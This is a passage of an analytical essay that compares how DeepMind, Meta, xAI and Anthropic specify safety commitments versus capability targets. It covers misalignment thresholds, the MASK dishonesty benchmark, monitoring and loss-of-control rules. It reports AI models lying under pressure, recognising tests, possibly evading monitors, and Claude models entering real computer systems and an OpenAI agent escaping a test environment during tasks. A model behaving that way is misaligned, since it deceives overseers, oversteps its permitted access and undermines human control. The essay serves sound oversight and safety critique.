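### What happens at the misalignment level

DeepMind has a separate tracked level for misalignment. A model reaches this level when it knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Classifying this as less than severe is odd. DeepMind reasons that misalignment risks may begin at this level but reach a severe scale only when models can also accelerate or automate AI research. The classification matters because DeepMind doesn't have to write a safety case for a model that has reached only a tracked level.

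DeepMind promises instead to carry out "periodic residual risk assessments of the misalignment risk posed". If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without more safeguards, it says "these will be applied". Its only example of such a safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring of high-risk uses. DeepMind doesn't say how often it will do the assessments or how much risk is unacceptable. Elsewhere in the framework, it says it may wait until a model has reached the level before choosing specific safeguards.

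DeepMind can approve a model at this level if it judges either that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second judgment is hard to rely on. A model at this level is, by definition, good at working out its situation and evading basic oversight, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it would be for a less capable model. Studying the model's internal workings might help, but DeepMind does not require this.

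The judgement applies to releases and high-risk internal uses, but not to further development. DeepMind could therefore decide that a model was too dangerous to use and keep training it, as long as it considered its security adequate. It may assess that security partly by how well competitors protect similar models. The framework does not commit DeepMind to pausing at this level.

Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become harder, as OpenAI has already found. *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) describes a response that DeepMind safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan proposed in September. They suggested limiting how many sequential calculation steps a model can do without leaving readable reasoning, or requiring developers to show that they can monitor less transparent models equally well. A limit on hidden steps could be a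 very precise safety rule, but they presented it as an option for developers and regulators, not as DeepMind policy.

Shah and Dragan wrote for the DeepMind Institute, a forum for researchers inside and outside the company (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute warned in its announcement that its contributors would not always agree and would probably change their minds.

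Hassabis used the same forum to propose a standards body led by the United States, having told his Stanford audience that he would probably present his ideas on regulation later in the year. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of release. He also said developers might need to slow down together if the situation became serious enough, but according to Сизов's account he did not specify what would trigger a slowdown. The proposal describes what a new institution should do more specifically than DeepMind's framework describes what DeepMind will do.

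### Criticism of the framework

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack review, calls the new version an improvement. It praises the tracked levels and the stronger security standard for models that people could misuse, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it calls the new governance section thin and criticizes DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

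The criticism of the governance section is easy to confirm. In its single paragraph, DeepMind says it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, but doesn't name them. Throughout the framework, an "appropriate governance function" makes the important decisions. DeepMind had been more open in 2025, when Dragan and colleagues named an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, another cofounder, and a separate review group led by two other executives. The company could improve its framework simply by saying which group makes which decisions.

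DeepMind partly defends relying on its own judgement. It writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that it can't always predict which safeguards future models will need. Two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, advised it on the misalignment section of an earlier version. But uncertainty is also a reason to let outsiders check DeepMind's judgements, and it promises to involve them only "where appropriate".

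### Scoring both sides

The table compares Hassabis's latest forecast with the research agenda and with the framework's rule on misalignment.

| Feature | AGI forecast | Research agenda | Misalignment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | AGI (1) | Oversight and monitoring methods (1) | Assessments of misalignment risk (1) |
| Date or trigger | Two to three years (1) | None (0) | Level that only DeepMind can recognise (0) |
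| Quantity | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Test of success | Einstein Test (1) | None (0) | "Acceptable" risk, as judged by DeepMind (0) |
| Resources or owner | None (0) | None for the research (0) | Unnamed "governance function" (0) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | None (0) | No release or high-risk internal use (1) |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The specificity gap is two points for the research agenda and one for the misalignment rule. A stricter marker would reject the Einstein Test because it covers only part of what Hassabis means by AGI, and the gaps would then fall to one point and zero. DeepMind's record is therefore only weak evidence for the critics' view, mainly because its plans for AGI are vague, not because its safety commitments are strong.

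The result would be different if the comparison used commercial plans to represent capabilities. Isomorphic's clinical trial plan scores two points higher than the misalignment rule and three higher than the research agenda. Google's companies can evidently set dates and name who is responsible when they have a product to deliver, but DeepMind has not done so for the safety of AGI, which Hassabis expects within three years.

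## Meta and xAI: computing targets and safety thresholds

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, state their clearest capability targets in terms of computing capacity. They announce how much they will have and when, but not what their AI systems will be able to do with it. Outsiders can partly check these targets from building permits, power contracts and satellite images, but a company can meet its target and still produce a disappointing model.

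### Gigawatts, chips and late models

In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power. Its first giant cluster, Prometheus, would come online in 2026 with about one gigawatt. A second, Hyperion, would grow to as much as five gigawatts over "several years", with no set deadline.

The purpose of this spending is much less clear. Meta writes that it wants to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", but gives no date or test for it. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reports that in June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new team. A gigawatt target doesn't cover data, which SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* calls Meta's newest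 advantage, and probably an underappreciated one.

Meta has been late to release its models. In April 2025, it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth as its most powerful model yet, but had not released it two months later, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta also missed a planned March 2026 release for its next major model, code-named Avocado, according to MediaPost. Meta had not publicly promised the March date, which came from people with knowledge of the plan.

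Musk's targets are larger. In July 2025 he said xAI aimed to have computing power equivalent to 50 million of Nvidia's H100 chips within five years. At 700 watts each, 50 million H100s alone would draw 35 gigawatts, though Musk expected newer chips to be much more efficient.

Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Park also reports that it rents chips to Google and Anthropic, so its total computing capacity is larger than what it has for its own models.

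xAI's main model target is Grok 5. In November 2025 Musk said the model was in training and that xAI aimed to release it in the first quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*. xAI missed that date. In August 2026 Musk said xAI would release it before the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), an AI vendor's blog post. Anna adds that Musk has discussed a size of roughly 6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and that SpaceX has named its Colossus II data centre as the training site.

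At six trillion parameters, Grok 5 would be about four times as large as Grok 4.6, which xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places in a "1.5T-scale" family. But a parameter count doesn't measure what a model can do. Meanwhile, xAI has released smaller updates. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a tool for coding and other work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents the most recent update, Grok 4.7, as a model for long-running tasks.

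### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) published its first finished safety framework on 20 August 2025. To address loss of control, it set one number. It would accept the risk of deploying a model if the model's dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was below 50 per cent.

Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). It tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Researchers put the model in a situation that encourages lying. In one example, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reproduces, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers then ask about the mammoths in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers.

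xAI counts an answer as a lie if the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions, so evasions and refusals lower it. The critique reports that Grok 2 lied on 63 per cent of the questions, answered honestly on 14 per cent, and did neither on the remaining 23 per cent. When it gave either a lie or an honest answer, it lied 82 per cent of the time. A model that lied on 49 questions out of 100 and dodged the other 51 would meet xAI's limit without giving a single honest answer.

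xAI did not explain why it chose 50 per cent. Its main model at the time, Grok 4, scored 43 per cent. Most leading models lied under pressure when *The MASK Benchmark*'s creators tested them, so a strict limit might have blocked much of the industry. That could explain a lenient number, but it doesn't show that the number is safe.

Even a much lower limit would not fix a deeper problem, which is that MASK mostly measures whether a model will follow an instruction at the expense of the truth. According to the critique, the greater danger is a model that secretly pursues its own goals and behaves honestly to gain people's trust. Such a model could get a perfect score, and it might also notice that a question about mammoths at a zoo is a test.

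xAI recognised some of these difficulties. xAI (2025), in the December update of its framework, called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It therefore measured tendencies that might make them more likely, such as deception and flattery, and planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. It also warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This is a reasonable case for measuring dishonesty, but a much weaker one for treating a score below 50 per cent as enough to accept the risk.

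### What happened when a model crossed the limit

xAI had a model over the limit within six days. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI released the model anyway and did not mention the limit in the card.

xAI did explain why it wasn't worried. It suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer anything that didn't show clear harmful intent. The model's dangerous abilities were also weaker than Grok 4's, and xAI expected people to use it mainly for coding. The weaker abilities are somewhat reassuring, because a less capable model can do less damage. The expected focus on coding is less reassuring, because coding agents can run programs and change files, so loss of control matters at least as much for them as for chatbots. xAI also wrote in the same card that it had run most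 of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat.

The rule contained no exception for coding models or weaker ones, and no steps for xAI to take if a model failed. In the December update, xAI kept the 50 per cent limit and added that the benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It gave the example of a model whose hacking abilities could help trusted defenders more than attackers.

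Results for other models show that even the number was less exact than it looked.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Below 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | Yes, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | No result | Unknown |

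The Grok 4 Fast figures come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI had not specified which mode of a model had to pass or which version of MASK it would use. It gave no result for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode because the test interferes with the instructions each agent receives. xAI could have closed these gaps by adding a sentence or two to the rule.

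xAI's other numerical limit concerned biological and chemical weapons. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This measures something much closer to the actual danger. But if each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The critique adds that xAI didn't say whether the limit applied to people using jailbreaks. A single reliable jailbreak could make the average almost irrelevant.

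### From a number to a judgement

xAI (2026) removed both numbers when it replaced the framework on 30 June. It now promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a safety margin. It bases this on tests, expert attempts to break the safeguards, and an overall judgement of the evidence. xAI explains that people use its models in too many ways for it to anticipate every risk, and that it may change its approach as it learns more.

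The new rule is stronger in one respect, because it bars xAI from proceeding, even with development, if it finds the risks unacceptable. METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's 2025 framework. But xAI doesn't publish the risk tiers behind this decision. It may have private numbers, since it adopts the terms of the European code of practice, which calls for measurable tiers. xAI still runs a version of MASK, listed in the Grok 4.6 card, but outsiders no longer have a limit to compare the result with.

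### Meta's new rules

Meta's rewritten framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, changes the response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may continue developing such a model only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The old rule applied only when Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, so the two rules may differ less in practice than in name. But the new framework's summary table is vaguer, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

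Meta also lowered the thresholds. Under the old framework, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one. The rules should therefore cover more models, although Meta can respond less drastically.

One of the new cybersecurity rules is very specific. Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges and ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate within ten attempts reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not deploy it until after harder tests. This threshold is fairly cautious, because a model that succeeds on only 13 per cent of individual attempts has about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. xAI's MASK rule also had a precise number, but Meta's rule measures a relevant ability and specifies what the company does next.

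The largest addition is a section on loss of control. Meta thinks it can't foresee every catastrophe that might follow, so it concentrates on two things people need in order to stay in control: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It describes four ways to lose them:

- AI development speeds up so much that testing can't keep pace.
- A model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use.
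- A model disables or corrupts its monitors.
- A model changes its behaviour to avoid detection.

A model first takes relatively simple tests, such as software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. In October 2025, Pachocki estimated that current models could do tasks of about five hours, so any competitive model from Meta should trigger the second stage. In that stage, Meta tests whether the model can do a senior research engineer's work, or evade monitoring while completing another task.

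Meta also defines when AI progress has accelerated substantially. In each of several fields, a model must master at least two of the latest benchmarks within six months of their release, and this must all happen within 18 months. Outsiders could check this far more easily than DeepMind's undefined "substantially". However, the result depends on how hard other people's benchmarks are, and Meta doesn't say what score counts as mastery.

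Meta's limits on bad behaviour are weaker. As an illustration, Meta would require a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK and at most 50 per cent on a test called Agent Misalignment. It doesn't explain how it scores either test. If the MASK score is the share of honest answers, or the share of answers that aren't lies, a model could lie on up to 60 per cent of the questions and pass, which would be even more lenient than xAI's limit. Meta says these numbers may change and are only part of a "holistic assessment".

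### What Meta leaves out

Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios and the full list of abilities a model would need to carry them out. It says it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. Security is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but it doesn't explain why Meta doesn't define phrases like "high consistency" and "reasonable confidence" in its tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

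Meta will send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to "relevant authorities" as appropriate, but has not promised to publish them. It names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible, and promises the director enough staff, money and computing power. It gives no amounts for these, although its chief executive has given a figure for the data centres.

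The framework also has no thresholds yet for a model escaping containment, for example by copying itself out of the company's systems. Meta considers the methods for assessing this too immature and lists it as a research topic. Three months after Meta published the framework, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

### Comparing the targets and the rules

| Feature | Meta's Prometheus | Meta's hacking rule | Grok 5 | xAI's 2025 MASK limit | xAI's 2026 rule |
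|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | Data centre (1) | Hacking tests (1) | Grok 5 (1) | Dishonesty (1) | Risk assessment (1) |
| Date or trigger | 2026 (1) | Result only Meta sees (0) | End of 2026 (1) | Score on a public test (1) | Level only xAI sees (0) |
| Quantity | About one gigawatt (1) | 75 per cent (1) | 6 trillion parameters (1) | 50 per cent (1) | None (0) |
| Test of success | Capacity online (1) | Hacking challenges (1) | Public release (1) | MASK (1) | "Acceptable" risk (0) |
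| Resources or owner | Computing budget (1) | Two named posts (1) | Colossus II (1) | Unnamed "risk owners" (0) | Unnamed "risk owners" (0) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | No deployment before harder tests (1) | None (0) | None (0) | No development, release or use (1) |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On this comparison, Meta is as specific about its planned safety measures as it is about its planned capabilities, although its loss-of-control limits would score lower than its hacking rule because their numbers are only illustrations. The Future of Life Institute still gave Meta a D+ and xAI an F overall, using evidence collected before xAI's latest rewrite.

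xAI's gap grew from one point to three when it dropped the MASK limit. That cost the public little protection, because xAI had set the limit high and released a model that exceeded it. But the limit had allowed anyone who read two of xAI's documents to see that the company had broken its own rule. Under the 2026 rule, xAI could release a model with the same dishonesty rate, call the risk acceptable, and leave outsiders with no published number to show otherwise.

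## System cards and risk reports: what is reported about the same model

System cards and risk reports contain far more results than xAI's MASK scores, including many that embarrass the company concerned. They are the best evidence that AI companies are not always vague about safety. But for many of the results, the companies do not say what would have been unacceptable.

### Three system cards

The comparison below uses three system cards that Anthropic published between September and November 2026. It counts only the executive summaries' statements on catastrophic risk and hacking from the first two, and a single alignment measure from the third. Such a small sample from one company can't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind report their results, but Anthropic's risk report and several outside reviews cover closely related models.

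Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

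| Feature | Hacking, Mythos 5.1 | Biological and chemical weapons, Mythos 5.1 | AI research, Opus 5.5 | Misalignment risk, Mythos 5.1 | Awareness of tests, Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Four, including ExploitBench | None | "Internal measures" | None | Automated behavioural audit |
| Number | None | None | None for the result | None | 43 per cent of transcripts |
| Uncertainty | None stated | "Some uncertainty" | None stated | More than before | Hard to interpret |
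| Earlier models | At or above Mythos 5 | None | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 | Up from "very low" to "low" | Up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 |
| Pass mark | None | Replacing rare experts | Sustained doubling of progress | None | None |
| Decision | Release with a wider safety margin | Release with Fable 5's safeguards | Release | Release | Release |

In the two summaries, Anthropic gives no more numbers for hacking than for misalignment. It names the hacking tests and ranks the model against its predecessors, but leaves the scores for the body of the card. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic set its classifiers to block more than strictly necessary, and warned that they would stop some harmless requests.

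The clearest thresholds are for dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This standard is exact, but the summary doesn't give the amount by which AI had sped up development, and a factor of 1.2 would leave a very different amount of time to prepare than a factor of 1.9.

Anthropic also reported bad results directly. When it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It had also got worse at handling conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The summary gives no minimum refusal rate that Opus 5.5 had to reach.

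Companies need a pass mark for a safety score, because somebody has to decide whether the score is good enough, but they don't need one to advertise a capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If the proof had taken 40 hours, customers would still have had a better model and Anthropic would have had no decision to reconsider.

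### The model that noticed the tests

The 43 per cent in the table is the best example of a precise safety number without a pass mark. It measures evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic used one AI system with interpretability tools to look for signs of this awareness inside Mythos 5.2, and a second system to score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action.

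Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure awareness, but objects that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The card's wording also makes it hard to tell how common the awareness was.

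The missing estimate matters a great deal because an audit can understate how often a model behaves badly when it doesn't suspect a test. If an audit finds bad behaviour in 1 per cent of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly in the 43 per cent where it acts on its awareness of a test, then all the bad behaviour comes from the other 57 per cent, where the rate is about 1.75 per cent.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. This possibility is relevant to the cases where Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests, since the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Publishing the rate of bad behaviour separately for the two groups of transcripts would at least show which error is more likely.

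### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that only its staff use. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

The August edition is 186 pages long and covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. One of them, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a broader index of capabilities, it was ahead by only about a month's normal progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release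 Model 2 but was not broadly slowing development.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out its argument about misalignment more formally than most safety documents do. It divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic knows about, an unknown severe kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown severe kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to cause, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then defends eight claims:

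1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harm without revealing it in their written reasoning.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
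6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This structure lets critics attack particular steps, which they can't do with a promise to take safety seriously. Its weakness is that the quantities are vague. One reader might take "very unlikely" in claim 3 to mean a 1 per cent chance, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 to mean that safeguards would prevent 70 per cent of the harm. Another might choose 5 per cent and 55 per cent. For the same expected harm, the second reader would calculate a risk 7.5 times as high.

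Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that two of these support calling such misalignment "unlikely", and that the other two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but a model that recognises tests could undermine several at once. Mowshowitz accepts the claim but finds the evidence on training especially hard for outsiders to judge.

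Claim 1 is based on tests suggesting that Anthropic's models are bad at reasoning invisibly, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if the models are better at this than it believes. This dependence is serious because OpenAI has already found that written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is to claim 6. If a model were misaligned across many situations and Anthropic did not know, Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment would already have failed. It is hard to see why safeguards that depend on some of the same methods would then work. Anthropic partly concedes this by claiming only that they are "somewhat likely" to work. Mowshowitz also points out that claim 8 alone rules out a "very low" rating, because the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

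### The incidents behind the higher rating

Anthropic said it raised the rating because uncertainty had increased after the summer's security incidents. It has described its investigation of those incidents in great detail.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and discovered a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

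Few capability results are more exact than this. It is somewhat reassuring that the scan found all four incidents again, but Anthropic already knew about them, so planted examples would have tested the scan better.

The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. When Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, it did not know that a version of the model had gained access to somebody else's computer systems a month earlier. The incident was far from catastrophic, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. But it is a problem for the report's argument, which relies on the company noticing trouble. Mowshowitz raised the same problem about the first three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

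Anthropic had reported the underlying behaviour in April, when it said that Claude Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It did not believe this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. Anthropic later noted that its earlier system cards had described both alignment problems behind the incidents. Those descriptions were accurate, but Anthropic had not fixed the problems.

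Mowshowitz lists other uncomfortable disclosures in the August report: training that put pressure on models' written reasoning, a production training run that included misaligned behaviour, and agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, adds that one of the classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed so much information it could have withheld.

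### METR's October review

On 20 October three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's argument. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators, and they did not have that access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review.

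They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

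These judgements are compatible. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe even if it has bad goals and nobody is watching it. Evaluators can also test many abilities directly by giving a model hard tasks, although it might deliberately fail them. Evidence about goals is harder to interpret when models can recognise tests.

In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. It also misread some subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended project, chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

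Limited capability is therefore a temporary reason for confidence, and METR's later work suggests that it may not last long. On 20 November, a month after the review, METR published tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these skills were improving quickly and warned that they were becoming harder to measure. If both trends continue, Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment and monitoring to justify the same rating, and Jurkovic and colleagues found its case weakest in those areas.

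Anthropic commented on the October review before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response but altered none of their conclusions, and Anthropic redacted nothing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November system card then presented the alignment risk of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as a change from its previous assessment. Presenting risk this way avoids repeating a long argument for every model, but a weakness in the original argument carries over to the next card unless Anthropic corrects it.

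### Greater access and more redactions

In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but not with the case for it. Much of the evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only the report to go on.

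METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field since its release. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but some of it became available only after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether the release was safe.

By the autumn METR had much better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Reviewers can therefore see a company's internal evidence and still be unsure whether a model has crossed a published threshold.

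The public could see little of the evidence behind this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since good evidence of how a company accelerates its research may also explain how to copy it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence it had to withhold. In November, its reviewers saw far more than they had in October, when they could publish everything they wrote, but readers had to take much of the new evidence on trust.

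Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it has close personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's critical October review. That review is evidence that METR doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic does, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR published it under terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication.

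### From the current model to the next one

A risk report can be detailed, candid and correct without committing a company to anything about its next model. Anthropic's August misalignment assessment covers only the models the company already had and how they might corrupt their successors. Mowshowitz would have liked it to project future risks and explain what Anthropic needed to do about them, though he accepted that the report was already long enough.

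Anthropic includes a "Looking forward" entry for each threat. The February summary for sabotage reads, "We hope to improve assessments and mitigations over time" to account for models' growing ability to subvert them. This scores at most one point on the six-feature checklist, for naming assessments and mitigations. In April, Anthropic repeated the hope and added two more, for wider monitoring and less concerning behaviour during training. It gave no dates or amounts for the new hopes, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap no longer has a dated alignment goal.

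The February report also shows why a risk rating can quickly become outdated. Anthropic wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything the models did. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider the danger "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. OpenAI and Anthropic both forecast automated research that would move them towards the second situation. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz thinks was several normal releases' worth of progress, arrived between the first two reports.

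Precise planning may be difficult because the risks are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra also thinks that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or disprove.

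That uncertainty makes it hard to promise a particular level of safety, but a company can still decide in advance how it will respond to a measurement it already makes. For example, Anthropic could announce that if its next model acts on its awareness of being tested in more than half of the audit transcripts, the company will not count good behaviour in the audit as evidence of alignment until it has measured how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and Anthropic might later find a better one, but readers of the next system card would know how the company had planned to respond to the percentage it reported.

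## What existing scores of safety plans measure

Companies make most of their standing promises about future models in their safety frameworks. Two organisations have scored those promises across the industry. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, marked twelve frameworks against a long list of criteria, and the Future of Life Institute had experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index*.

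### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against standards borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Under these standards, a company should identify the risks, decide how much risk it will accept, describe the safeguards that keep risk below that level, and establish who makes the decisions and who checks them. These four parts count equally and are divided into 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI published each company's score on every criterion, with its reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

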